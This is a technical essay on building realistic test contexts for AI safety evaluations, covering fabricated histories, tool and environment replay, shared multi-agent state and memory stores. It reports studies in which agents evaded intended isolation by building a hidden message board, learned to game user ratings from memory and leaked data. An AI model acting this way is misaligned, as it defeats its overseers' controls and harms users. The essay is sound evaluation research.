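To test a model in a rare situation, a tester can write the user messages and tool results, let the model write every assistant turn, and keep only the runs that reach that situation. This is slow, but the remaining contexts are distributed exactly as such contexts are in full runs of the same scenario, and the assistant turns contain no foreign style, tags or reasoning markers. On newer Claude models, this is also the only way to get a history that includes Claude's private reasoning, provided the tester resends everything unaltered.

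Sampling in stages reduces the number of samples needed to reach a rare situation. Suppose a model reaches the situation only by taking three unlikely steps in a row, each with a probability of one in 20. A tester who restarted from the beginning each time would need about 8,000 runs to get one example. If the tester instead samples the first step until the model takes it, keeps that reply and moves on to the next step, the whole history takes about 60 samples. This slightly distorts how often each history appears, because some versions of the first step make the later ones less likely. The tester can correct for this by weighting each history by the chance that its later steps would follow.

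Text is on-policy only if the model produced it in the same context in which the test presents it. A history that a model wrote on request, as fiction or as an argument for an assigned side, differs from one it would have produced in the middle of a task. In the main experiment by Wang and colleagues, Opus 4.5 had written the inserted text on request, yet it disowned about a third of the inserted reasoning and opening words.

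Self-sampled histories can still contain clues in the parts that the tester wrote, such as a tool result that contradicts an earlier step. Testers also can't sample histories of behavior that the model practically never shows, which is why Wang and colleagues had no control for the 88 percent. If a million samples contain no theft, the tester can report that the model rarely starts a theft in that scenario, but must use a history the model did not write to find out whether it would finish one.

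That test is useful in its own right because deployed models receive histories they didn't write. A company may switch models in the middle of a conversation, and an attacker who controls the software around a model can insert replies. A tester who accurately reproduces such a history measures how the model will behave in that situation, including how often it disowns the earlier replies.

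## Files, sessions and side effects that lie outside the context

An exact copy of the tokens gives a tester the right distribution for the model's next reply. But agents make many calls in a row, and from the second call on, the context also contains whatever the tools have returned. Those results come from files, databases and websites, which a transcript records only in part. Hydari and Iqbal treat tools and their surroundings as a separate layer in their typology of why an agent's runs differ, alongside sampling, server arithmetic and the way the harness builds the context. They point out that a fixed random seed can't keep a web page from changing or a request to an outside service from timing out.

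### One call and many calls

Let $c_t$ be the context at call $t$, and let $e_t$ be the state of the environment, meaning everything outside the context that can affect what a tool returns. One round of an agent's work then has three steps:

$$a_t \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad (o_t, e_{t+1}) = F(a_t, e_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = (c_t, a_t, o_t)$$

The model samples an action $a_t$, such as a command. The environment carries it out in state $e_t$, returns an observation $o_t$ and moves to a new state. The harness appends the action and the observation to the context, and the next round begins. If the environment involves chance, such as a randomly generated login code, its random numbers count as part of $e_t$.

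A frozen model's next output depends on the environment only through the context, so a tester needs no login server to count how often a model that finds its supervisor's password goes on to output a login command. To find out what the model does after logging in, the tester needs something that accepts the password, shows the supervisor's account and responds to the model's actions there.

A fabricated history is therefore faithful for the next output whatever the environment contains, and for later outputs only while the test environment answers as the real one would. The reasoning is the same as for two servers that round differently. If a real run and a test run start from the same context and use the same random draws, they can separate only after a call that the two environments answer differently. If $P(A)$ is the probability of some event in a real run of $n$ calls, and $Q(A)$ is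 its probability in a test run, then

$$|P(A) - Q(A)| \le \Pr(\text{the environments answer at least one of the } n \text{ calls differently})$$

The test environment doesn't have to be an exact copy, because only its responses to commands matter. For example, a file that no command reads can have any contents.

The chance of a mismatch grows quickly with the number of calls in a run. If each call has an independent 5 percent chance of touching state that the tester failed to match, a 20-call run has a 36 percent chance ($0.95^{20}$) of avoiding any mismatch, and a 50-call run has an 8 percent chance. Codex can make hundreds of calls for one request, and at 200 calls fewer than one run in 25,000 would avoid a mismatch. For 90 percent of 50-call runs to avoid one, the tester would have to reduce the chance per call to about 0.2 percent.

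Real mismatches are correlated. An agent that looks in one wrongly rebuilt folder will probably look there again, so the same number of mismatches affects fewer runs. Many mismatches are also harmless, such as a different timestamp in a log.

Some tool calls have lasting effects. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, compared 1,085 pairs of runs in which the same model did the same task, with one wrong but valid argument inserted into the first tool call of one run. The insertion raised the error rate from 52.4 to 74.5 percent. Where the altered call ran without an error message, the rise was 44.7 percentage points, presumably because the model had less reason to suspect a problem. Part of the rise may be the inserted mistake itself, because Gurram altered the request rather than the tool's answer, and the scoring checks the arguments of calls. Even so, a panel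 of model graders put the rise at only 2.5 points, which suggests that testers who have models grade their runs may miss such errors.

With a fabricated history, it is also unclear what "the real environment" refers to, because the events never happened. A history that mentions three file names is compatible with any contents of those files. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, use the term belief state for the distribution over possible environments given the actions and observations so far. If $b(e \mid c)$ is the probability of environment $e$ given the history in $c$, the rate of an event $A$ is

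$$P(A \mid c) = \sum_e b(e \mid c)\, P(A \mid c, e)$$

A test in one sandbox, an isolated computer system built for the test, measures the model's behavior with only one version of the files that its context doesn't mention. If the behavior depends on what the model finds in those files, the tester has to try several versions of them.

### A deleted file that is still there

Suppose a fabricated history shows an agent cleaning up a project folder. At step 30 the agent deletes a file of old customer records, and the tool result confirms the deletion. The tester wants to know what the agent tells the user about the deletion. If the model's next output is a message to the user, the test can end there, and no real folder is needed.

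In some samples the model will first list the folder to check its work. The file will still be there, because the deletion took place only in the text, so the listing will contradict the earlier context. The model might then delete the file again, search for a program that keeps restoring it, tell the user that the deletion failed, or suspect a test. After a real deletion, the listing would have confirmed that the file was gone, and the agent would have moved on. A tester counting destructive commands would therefore find more than real runs contain, and one studying honesty would be grading the report of a failure that would not have occurred.

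If the tester removes the file from the sandbox before the test, the listing will be correct. But a real deletion could have had other effects, such as freeing disk space or making a program that was reading the file crash and log an error. The tester has to judge which of these the model might look at.

### Where tools keep their state

Files are the easiest kind of state to inspect and copy. A data-analysis agent may also load a table into a running Python program at step 3 and refer to it by a short variable name at step 40. If a tester supplies the transcript but starts a new program, the first command that uses the variable fails. A browser may be logged in to a site through a token that appears nowhere in the transcript. The transcript may also show that the agent started a web server or a long calculation in the background, when no such job is running in the tester's sandbox.

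*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) measured how well a fresh environment can reproduce such state. The study used AppWorld, a test environment that simulates apps such as Spotify, Gmail and a phone, which an agent operates by writing Python code. Liu and Lu reran the recorded code from all 71 failed runs of an agent built on a 2024 version of GPT-4o, each in a fresh environment. No model took part in the replay, so any mismatch came from the environment or the replay software.

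With the original runs' declared settings, 42 of the 71 replays reproduced the printed output, the database changes and the benchmark's verdict. When Liu and Lu also reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 did. The difference was closely tied to logins. All 41 runs with at most one login request matched with or without the resets. Of the 30 runs with more, one matched without the resets and 27 with them, though these runs also tended to be longer and to use more apps.

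Most of the mismatches were superficial. In 25 of the 29 failed replays, the first difference was in text about when a login token would expire. When Liu and Lu ran the rest of the code, 24 of the 25 ended with the right databases and verdict, and the other did not finish. Recorded code doesn't react to a changed expiry time, but Liu and Lu point out that a live agent might.

The other four failed replays had the opposite problem. They printed the right text and received the right verdict, but the phone app's database differed, including its text messages and password-reset codes. A tester who compared only what the agent saw would have accepted all four.

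Even the full set of checks can miss a difference that affects later calls. One of the 71 runs logged in 20 times, but its output showed only the first token. With the resets, the rebuilt environment issued the same token every time, as in the original run. Without them, it issued 20 different tokens. Both versions passed every check. Liu and Lu then had each version log out with its latest token and try to change a playlist with its first one. The change went through in the version with different tokens, but the app refused it in the other version because the logout had cancelled the only token. The running program kept the list of cancelled tokens in memory, so copying the databases would not have reproduced it. This was one run with added code, and Liu and Lu make no claim about how common such cases are.

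*Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, raises the same problem for screenshots. A hidden configuration file can change while the screen looks the same. The study therefore treats two states as equivalent only if they also respond the same way to later actions. This is the right standard for a replay, but a tester can't try every later action and has to choose the ones the model is likely to take.

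### Playing back recorded results

A tester who has a log of a real run can store its tool results and return them when the model makes the same calls. This takes few resources, touches no live system, and gives exactly the right results as long as the model repeats the recorded calls.

Replaying recorded responses causes problems when the model makes a new request. Hydari and Iqbal give an example in which one run of a data agent queries a database for customers whose status is "active", while another run queries for "active" or "pending". A recording of the first run has no response to the second query. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) concludes that stored responses are not enough if the agent makes different calls, and that testers need an explicit rule for calls without a match.

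*GroupTravelBench* (2026), which tests agents on planning group trips, collected a large stock of tool results in advance, but small variations in the wording of a request still left some calls without a match. For those calls, its software finds the eight most similar recorded calls and has a model write a plausible result based on them. It keeps these invented results out of the main store, which holds only recorded ones.

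If a tester discarded every run containing a call that isn't in the recording, the remaining runs would be those in which the model behaved much like the one that made the recording. For example, if a new model habitually searched other people's folders, nearly all the runs that showed this habit would contain unrecorded calls, and the tester would discard them.

The order of the calls matters too. In the example of the deleted file, the agent may list the folder with the same command before and after the deletion. Software that matches only on the command could return the earlier listing, which still shows the file. For faithful replay, *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a paper on multi-agent systems, requires the software to check both the position in the run and the content of the request before it returns a recorded result. The recording must also include every model response, tool result,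 outside input and scheduling decision that affects the state.

Replay software can cover less than its users may assume. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system that records agent runs and can replay them with stored model replies. In ten replays it never called a live model, but only two finished, because the system replaced the model's replies but not the tools' results, and the replayed agent sent its tool calls to the live environment. In one check, the replay tried to open a real network connection to the machine named in the recording. If a recorded call had paid an invoice, replaying it could have paid the invoice again.

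### Having a model play the tools

Many testers now replace the real tools with a language model, which can produce an answer to any call, including calls that no recording contains. However, its answers may not stay consistent with each other over a run.

Liu and colleagues tested seven models on 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments, such as a system for managing investment funds. They gave each model the complete stored data, the call and the source code of the tool. The model had to predict the text that the tool would return and every change to the stored data, and the researchers checked both predictions by running the code. These are the results for GPT-5.4:

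| Changes the call made to the stored data | Returned text correct | Resulting data correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 100% |
| 1–2 | 80% | 40% |
| 3–6 | 75% | 17.5% |
| 7–12 | 74% | 26% |

GPT-5.4 did about equally well on the text however much a call changed, but much worse on the data once a call changed anything. The other models had the same difficulty. Across all the calls that changed something, they got the resulting data right between 10 and 23 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues attribute the occasional better score on the largest changes to calls that repeat one simple change many times.

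Models often left out secondary effects of an action. For four of the seven models, between 50 and 64 percent of the wrong predictions on calls with three or more changes had exactly the right text. The agent can't see such an error when it happens. A simulated bank might confirm a transfer but fail to lower the sender's balance, and the agent would see the contradiction only when it checked the account many calls later. A simulator that stores no data and has to work out the current state from the conversation can also lose earlier changes, which Liu and colleagues call state drift.

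These scores are probably lower than a careful tester would get. One wrong value makes the whole prediction wrong, and some values, such as a time the tool reads from a clock, can't be predicted from the data and code. Liu and colleagues also ran the models with reasoning switched off.

Other tests report better results, partly because they are less demanding. *SynthTools* (2025) had a model judge the responses of simulated tools and reports that 86 percent were correct. The judge was right in 97 percent of the cases that the researchers could check. *Gecko* (2026) tested whether a model could still tell if an agent had completed its task when simulated tools replaced real ones. The model recognized 96.7 percent of the successes with real tools and 91.3 percent with simulated ones, and 87.5 percent of the failures in both cases. Liu and colleagues found most errors in the data behind the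 responses, which neither test compares with the data of a real tool.

One way to avoid drift is to write the simulator as ordinary code, which stores its data and updates them by fixed rules. *MCP-Persona* (2026) did this for 14 tools from the workplace app Lark, after recording how the real tools behave. On 50 real interactions, the simulated replies were about three times as similar to the real ones as replies from a simulator based only on the documentation, which tended to return generic error messages instead of the server's specific ones. *MCP-Persona* copied the exact starting state of each interaction into the simulator. This makes the comparison fair, but testers who fabricate a history also have to decide what the starting state should be, which the comparison leaves out.

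OpenAI has the most direct evidence about safety tests. Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the environment error in their ChatGPT forecasts came from a mismatch in the sampling software, which they have since fixed. They consider tools that depend on outside state a more fundamental obstacle. To study it, they took roughly 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with Codex and had a newer model, GPT-5.5, redo the last turn of each while GPT-5.4 simulated the tools' responses.

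GPT-5.4 had four aids. It could see the original run, so that it could return the same result for the same call, run commands in a copy of the code as it was at the time, look up past tool calls and their results, and read from network services without changing anything on them. To test how realistic the simulation was, the researchers showed a second copy of GPT-5.4 the real and simulated endings in random order and had it pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5 percent of the time when it had all four, which is about the rate expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 redid its own turns in this set-up, its rates of misbehavior were similar to those in the real data.

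This is encouraging, but the judge checked whether the text was plausible, not the state behind it. The copy of the code probably helped a lot to keep that state consistent, because a file that a command really deletes stays deleted. The researchers used only records for which OpenAI had the full code, and many testers would not have that code. They add that the original run is less useful when the new model takes a very different path. A simulator could therefore be accurate for an old model's calls but much less accurate for its successor's.

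The original run also helps the simulator reproduce failures, such as a service that was briefly unavailable. According to Williams and colleagues, unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behavior, so a simulation in which every tool works would leave out some of the situations where a model is most likely to misbehave.

### Rebuilding the environment

Real software in a sandbox keeps its own state, so deletions and balances persist, but it is difficult to put the software into the state that the history describes. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model trained for office and coding tasks, notes that "Tokens tell only half of the story." Its training system restores a saved snapshot if it has one. Otherwise, it can rebuild a fixed starting state and repeat the earlier actions in order. It then compares fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from the contents, and rejects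 the rebuilt environment if they don't match.

When only the log of a real run survives, a tester can use the recorded results to estimate the environment in which the run began. *Trace2Eval* (2026) does this for coding agents. Its software estimates the starting files and installed programs, sets up a sandbox with them and repeats every recorded tool call in the original order. A model scores how closely each new result matches the original. A low score suggests a missing file or the wrong version of a program. Other agents then correct the estimate, and the process repeats.

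*Trace2Eval* takes a full score on every call as a sign that the working context is equivalent for the recorded run. A full score doesn't show that the sandbox would answer new calls correctly. If the original agent opened 40 files in a project of 5,000, the recorded results contain almost no information about the contents of the other 4,960. Even parts the run did use can differ, as in the replays by Liu and Lu that passed every check and then treated the same token differently.

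A tester who invents a history can avoid much of the work of matching the environment to it by building the two together. To show that the agent deleted a file, for example, the tester deletes one in a sandbox and copies the actual result into the history instead of making up a confirmation. A later directory listing then agrees with the text. This approach also gives the history realistic error messages and file sizes, which are hard to invent. It takes longer than typing the history by hand, though, and works only for actions that a sandbox can carry out.

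Such a sandbox also has to be separate for each sample. If the model deletes a folder in the first of 100 samples, the folder must still be there when the second starts. *Replayable Financial Agents* recommends that testers reset the simulated state between attempts whenever tools can change it.

### Messages, payments and people who react

Some actions affect things outside any sandbox. Suppose a fabricated history says that an agent emailed a supplier on Monday to cancel an order. The model's next output will be faithful to the real case, because it doesn't depend on the supplier. By Wednesday, however, a real supplier might have accepted the cancellation, demanded a fee or telephoned the agent's employer. The tester has to write that reply, and neither the model nor the history determines which one is right. The tester can try several replies to see how the model responds to each, but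 estimating the overall rate of misbehavior would also require knowing how often real suppliers send each kind.

A simulated bank can return a convincing receipt, but no money moves, so no goods arrive and no fraud department calls about the transfer. A tester who needs those later events must simulate them too.

Testing on the real systems instead would make the answers correct but defeat the purpose of the test. Williams and colleagues note that an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the very harms the researchers are trying to forecast, such as leaking sensitive information. The samples would also no longer come from the same situation, because a tester can restore a sandbox after every sample but can't take back an email. For example, a supplier who has received 99 cancellations of the same order will not react to the hundredth as they did to the first.

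Companies usually deal with this by testing an agent's tool calls but not their effects. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes testing a commercial customer-service agent with simulated customers. The agent chose and ordered its tool calls as it would in real service, but tools that change anything returned invented responses in the correct format. A batch of 100 conversations took less than ten minutes, and the tests caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration before customers encountered them. The tests could not cover the behavior of the company's internal systems, delays, stored state or side effects. This is a sensible way to find out which refunds an agent would try to issue, but it can't show what the agent would do if a refund went through twice.

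People in the conversation raise the same issue, since a simulated user may not answer as a real one would. The effect may be small in ordinary chats. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns of conversation instead of one and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. This result was preliminary and came from fairly short exchanges, so it is probably weak evidence about an agent that negotiates with someone for a week.

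### Agents that share an environment

When several agents work in one environment, each agent's actions can change what the others read. For $N$ agents with contexts $c^1, \dots, c^N$ and a shared environment $e$, the state of the whole group is

$$(c^1, c^2, \dots, c^N, e)$$

Each agent's next output still depends only on its own context, so a tester can replay one agent's next step from that context alone. To replay later steps, the tester also needs the shared environment, the other agents and the order in which they act. An agent may act differently depending on whether it reads a shared file just before or just after another agent edits it.

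Testers may not know that the agents share anything. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI had meant to keep many agents isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, which they made by creating folders in the cache of a system for installing software packages. Each agent's context could include only the messages it had read, so part of the group's state was outside any one agent's context. A tester who rebuilt one agent's sandbox from its own transcript might have copied its files and programs correctly but overlooked the package cache.

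A recording of the board solves this only as long as the replayed agent does what the original agent did. While it only reads, it sees the old messages as they appeared, and its behavior will be faithful. If it posts a question that the original agent never asked, the recording contains no answer, although hundreds of other agents might have replied in the real environment. To get their replies, the tester would have to run those agents too, each from its own context at that moment.

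## Retrieved memory and the fabrication of memories

A file affects an agent's output only after the model reads it, whereas the harness chooses some notes from a memory store and puts them in the context before the model runs. To test how a model behaves after a month with one user, a tester therefore has to decide which notes would have been saved during that month and which of them the harness would choose.

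### From a conversation to a note in the context

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of a memory system into extraction, retrieval and formatting. Extraction turns a conversation into short notes, usually by instructing a language model to pick out what is worth keeping. If a user complains at length about a night of failed backups, the note might be "User's backups run on server 4."

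The system then makes the notes searchable. A program called an embedding model converts each note into a list of numbers, often many hundreds of them, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. These lists form an index. When the user sends a new message, the system converts it in the same way and scores each note by how close its list is to the message's list. If every list has a length of one, the usual score, cosine similarity, is

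$$s(q, m) = \sum_i q_i m_i$$

where $q$ is the list for the message, also called the query, and $m$ is the list for the note. With lists of only two numbers, a query of (0.6, 0.8) and a note of (0.8, 0.6) score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while a note of (1, 0) scores 0.6.

The system keeps either the few notes with the highest scores or all notes that score above a set threshold. It then formats them and adds them to the context, for example as a bulleted list before the user's message. The model doesn't receive the other notes.

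Some products skip the ranking. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites system prompts that users have extracted from chatbots, which suggest that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually put a fixed set of notes about the user in the context at the start of each conversation. In that design, the system decides what to leave out when it writes the notes.

### Memory in ChatGPT, Claude and two open systems

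ChatGPT's memory began in 2024 as a list of notes that the model saved during a conversation, mostly after a strong cue such as a request to remember something. In 2025 OpenAI added a background process that goes through a user's past chats and writes a combined memory from them. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the 2026 version, which also revises the memory as time passes. For example, after a user's trip to Singapore, it changes a note that the user is going there in July to a note that the user went there in July 2026. ChatGPT's behavior can therefore change even if the user has written nothing in the meantime.

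According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the memory can draw on past chats, saved notes, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT searches the user's history only when that is likely to help. Users can read a summary of the memory, and a list of sources may appear under a reply, but OpenAI warns that both can be incomplete. Someone who saved both still couldn't be sure of having the text that the model received.

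Claude now saves its memory during a conversation as short files, one for each topic. An older version summarized conversations afterwards and updated the summary every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that users can read, edit or delete each file, and that Claude leaves out sensitive subjects such as health and religion unless the user chooses otherwise. Claude can also search a user's old chats when asked. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that these searches appear in the conversation as tool calls, so a transcript at least records that a search took place.

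Open systems are easier to copy. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu et al., 2026) describes the memory of OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, as plain text files that the agent reads and writes without a separate retrieval step. Copying the files copies the entire memory. Mem0, a memory system that developers can add to any model, uses a language model to extract notes, merges them with the existing ones and retrieves them for new conversations. To reproduce what Mem0 would do next, a tester needs the notes, the extraction prompt and the retrieval software.

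### One call and the conversations after it

Retrieved notes are part of the context, so a tester with the exact context of a call can replay it without the memory store. The store begins to matter with the next message, because the harness may then choose different notes. Let $M_t$ be the store when the user sends message $u_t$. One exchange then has three steps:

$$c_t = (R(u_t, M_t),\, u_t), \qquad y_t \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = W(M_t, u_t, y_t)$$

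$R$ is retrieval, including the index, the embedding model, the number of notes kept and the formatting. $W$ is the rule for writing notes. The formula leaves out earlier turns of the same conversation, which the harness would also include. To reproduce a series of conversations, the tester has to copy $M_t$, $R$ and $W$ as well as the model's weights.

$W$ is often a language model too, so two runs that begin with the same store and the same message may save different notes. $W$ can also add errors. In an example from Al-Tawaha and colleagues, one email promises an employee £15,000 in severance and another promises a colleague £25,000. The memory system condenses them into a note that European staff receive £15,000 to £25,000. When a third employee asks what to expect, the assistant answers £20,000, a figure in neither email. This mistake would probably not appear in a test that stored the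 two emails word for word.

Such errors can grow when a system summarizes its own summaries. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) calls this semantic drift and gives the example of a user's preference whose recorded strength changes as the system rewrites the note. A test that starts with a newly written memory store misses any changes that a year of rewriting would cause.

### How one new note can hide another

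Suppose that an agent looks after a company's computers and retrieves two notes for each request. A user writes that last night's backup failed and asks the agent to get it running again. The store holds three notes about backups, and then the agent saves a fourth after an unrelated job:

| Note | Score | In context before the new note | In context after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nightly backup runs on server 4. | 0.82 | yes | yes |
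| Backups now take 40 minutes. (new) | 0.80 | – | yes |
| Never use the supervisor's account for backups. | 0.79 | yes | no |
| The May backup failed because the disk was full. | 0.78 | no | no |

The new note pushes the rule about the supervisor's account out of the context, though the rule is still in the store. If the model uses the account without permission in 2 percent of replies when the rule is in the context and in 30 percent when it is missing (both rates are invented), saving a harmless note about timing raises the rate fifteenfold. If the new note had scored 0.785, the context and the model's behavior would have stayed the same.

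Changes in the retrieval software can have the same effect. If an updated embedding model raised the score of the note about the May failure by 0.02 and left the other scores unchanged, that note would displace the rule. The user could also displace the rule by rewording the request, since every score depends on the query.

A rule near the cutoff is also likely to drop out of the context as the store grows. If each new note has a 1 percent chance of scoring above 0.79 for this request, the rule has a 37 percent chance of still being retrieved after 100 new notes and a 5 percent chance after 300. Testing the agent on its first day would not reveal this.

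Pulipaka and colleagues kept the notes the same and raised only the minimum retrieval score that a note needed to enter the context, from 0 to 0.6. The average failure rate fell from 50 percent to zero on questions where notes from an unrelated part of the user's life could distort the answer, but rose from 20 to 97 percent on questions that the model could answer well only by using a note.

### Writing the retrieved text by hand

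A tester can fabricate a memory either by typing notes straight into the context, as though the harness had retrieved them, or by filling a store and letting the retrieval software choose from it. Like other fabricated contexts, such as the one in which an agent found its supervisor's password, typed notes let the tester measure what the model does in the situation but not how often real use leads to it. Filling a store also tests whether the harness would retrieve the notes, if the store and the requests resemble real ones.

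Pulipaka and colleagues wrote notes into the system prompts of 18 models and asked 400 questions designed to reveal misuse of memory. Half tested whether irrelevant notes leaked into an answer. The other half tested sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's recorded beliefs when the question called for an objective answer. The median failure rates were 53 percent for leakage and 98 percent for sycophancy. GPT-5.2 did best, with rates of 4 and 59 percent.

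These figures overstate how often ordinary replies fail. A model failed a question if any one of three replies was bad, so a 53 percent failure rate could mean that anywhere from 18 to 53 percent of replies were bad. The researchers also used a search to select the combinations of notes and questions most likely to make a set of models fail. Swapping notes between questions cut the leakage rate to between a half and a twelfth of its original value, which supports the claim that the notes caused the failures.

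In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested what they call deployment-time reward hacking. They wrote 40 cases in which an agent's memory recorded its past actions and how users had rated them, and then gave the agent a new request. In one, a medical agent had earned good ratings by reassuring people and suggesting deep breathing. When the next user reported being shot, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same response. With such memories, leading models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed past ratings against the interests of the user or company in more than 60 percent of cases. They never did so without the memories. The researchers used hand-written memories for most of this work to have more control, and report similar results when they simulated whole interactions.

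*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) studies how notes in an agent's memory change the settings it chooses when it calls a tool. The researchers varied the share of biased notes in the context from 0 to 100 percent and found that a small share already had nearly the full effect. They also tested agents with neutral notes to measure how much of the change came merely from having a memory. The drift persisted when complete memory systems stored and delivered the notes.

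### Filling the store

Bensal and colleagues compared a conversation with the memory of that conversation. They took 598 questions about science, medicine and ethics and had a model invent a plausible mistake that a user might make about each one. Two model instances then played the user and the assistant in a short conversation in which the user expressed the mistake. Finally, the tested model answered the original question, either with the full conversation in its context or with the notes that Mem0, MemOS or Zep, three commercial memory systems, had extracted from it. The researchers counted how often a model that answered correctly on its own switched to the user's mistaken answer. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

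| What the model received | Science and medicine | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

A tester who pasted the whole conversation into the context would have measured a rate of 5.7 percent on the ethical questions, compared with 42.1 percent in a product that used Mem0. Bensal and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to extraction, which kept the user's claim and dropped the discussion around it. Length has little to do with it, since Mem0 supplied an average of only 47 tokens of notes per ethical question. When they had the assistant push back against the mistake, Zep's rate on the ethical questions fell from 24.8 to 15.7 percent, but Mem0's barely changed until the user also admitted the error, when it fell to 6.9 percent. The wording that introduced the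 notes in the prompt also mattered, though less than the notes themselves.

This test used each memory system's real extraction software to create the notes, instead of typing them in. But each store held notes from only one conversation, about the same question the model was asked next, so the system had no other notes to choose from. The experiment shows what happens once the note about the mistake is in the context, but it hardly tests whether the system would retrieve that note from among a thousand others.

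*MemEvoBench* (2026) skips the conversations and supplies a ready-made pool of notes, some correct and some misleading. For example, an agent might save a user's report that caffeine relieves headaches as a fact after a positive reaction. The benchmark tests how well a model copes with a contaminated memory, but not how the memory becomes contaminated.

### Behavior as the memory grows

Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B build its own memory by completing three rounds of ordinary software repairs and then summarizing the strategies that had worked. With those strategies in its context, the agent refused 54.4 percent of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4 percent before the repairs. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent, although the weights had not changed. Telling the agent to treat the memories as references and decide independently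 raised refusals only to 66.9 percent.

The change can be sudden. In a second experiment, the researchers simulated 100 rounds of customer service and gave the agent, based on Qwen2.5-72B, the same ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behavior was steady until round 60 and then became much less safe, so testing that stopped at round 50 would have missed the change. The researchers found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, from which it apparently learned that refunds earn good ratings. One simulated history with ten test requests is too little evidence to tell how common such jumps are.

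A rising number of failures over time doesn't by itself show that memory is the cause. Al-Tawaha and colleagues had an email agent process 1,867 messages from the mailbox of an employee at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Violations such as leaks of private information accumulated, but they did so even for an agent with no memory, because the emails grew more sensitive as the company neared collapse.

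They therefore designed a test that kept the requests the same. They built a store from the first 200 messages of a history, froze it so that the test couldn't add to it, and gave the agent 40 test requests. Then they rebuilt the store from the first 400 messages and gave the agent the same requests, and so on. A failure counted against the memory only if the agent with memory misbehaved, the agent without memory did not, and the harmful content came from the stored notes. They did this for eight kinds of memory and three sets of messages: about 4,000 invented interactions at a medical practice, about 4,000 at a university registrar's office, and the real Enron mail.

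With the invented histories, memory designs that searched broadly through old notes eventually caused failures on about 30 to 50 percent of requests, while a design that kept only recent messages stayed at about 10 to 20 percent. These rates are much higher than ordinary users would see because the researchers picked requests that had caused trouble in a pilot run, but randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend. Shuffling the messages left most of the increase in place, so the store's contents seem to matter more than the order in which they arrived, which makes testing easier. One design that organizes notes in a tree was an exception and did much better after a full shuffle.

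The OpenClaw tests in the same paper show that a tester who types only a dangerous note into the context can miss the effect of harmless notes around it. In each of 20 programming tasks, the agent's memory contained a note, written by the agent itself, describing a routine that would expose passwords or keys. The researchers kept this note the same and surrounded it with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated notes. Exposures increased in all seven combinations of model and platform that they tried. With GPT-5.4, the exposure rate reached 10 percent on OpenClaw and 30 percent on SecLaw, a similar platform, though 20 tasks are too few to conclude much from the gap.

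### Why invented stores differ from real ones

Invented notes tend to be more relevant than real ones. In *PersistBench*, the search shaped the notes around the question, and the researchers then added unrelated ones, bringing the average to ten per user. A real store holds many half-relevant notes, and retrieval has to choose which of these to put in the context.

Real stores also contain errors and contradictions. In OpenAI's example of an outdated memory, ChatGPT recommends late-night food in Singapore to a user who has gone home. In a case from Al-Tawaha and colleagues, the agent took an old postal code from memory even though the email it was answering contained a correction. A tester who invents a consistent life story for a user won't produce such conflicts unless they plan them.

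Who wrote the notes matters, as it does for earlier replies, because a model may respond differently to text it would not have written. But a real store may also have been written by someone or something other than the model. Anthropic lets users import memories from other companies' assistants, and when a company replaces a model, the new one may inherit the old notes. A store by another author is realistic for those users but not for someone who has always used the same model.

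Generated conversations also lack variety. *DolphinBench* (2026) tests agents on memories of office work using three invented users. According to its limitations section, the generated histories may miss the range of writing styles, languages and habits in real conversations. Asking people whether each conversation looks real won't reveal this, because each may be plausible even if the whole set is too uniform. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) therefore compares entire sets of simulated and real dialogues on eight features, including length, emotion, knowledge and error.

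### Comparisons with real histories

Bensal and colleagues had people rate 50 invented conversations of each kind alongside 50 real ones. The share of conversations that at least one of four raters found very realistic was 96 percent for the real ones, 82 percent for the invented ones about ethics, and 38 percent for the invented ones about science. These ratings are opinions about the text, and the researchers didn't run the memory systems on the real conversations.

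Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that their agents failed less often with the real Enron mail than with the invented histories. In both cases, though, failures rose with the size of the store, and the memory designs ranked in the same order. This suggests that invented histories can show which design is safer even when the failure rates are wrong. The comparison is weak evidence of how far off the rates are, because an invented medical practice in 2026 and a real energy company in 2001 differ in many other ways.

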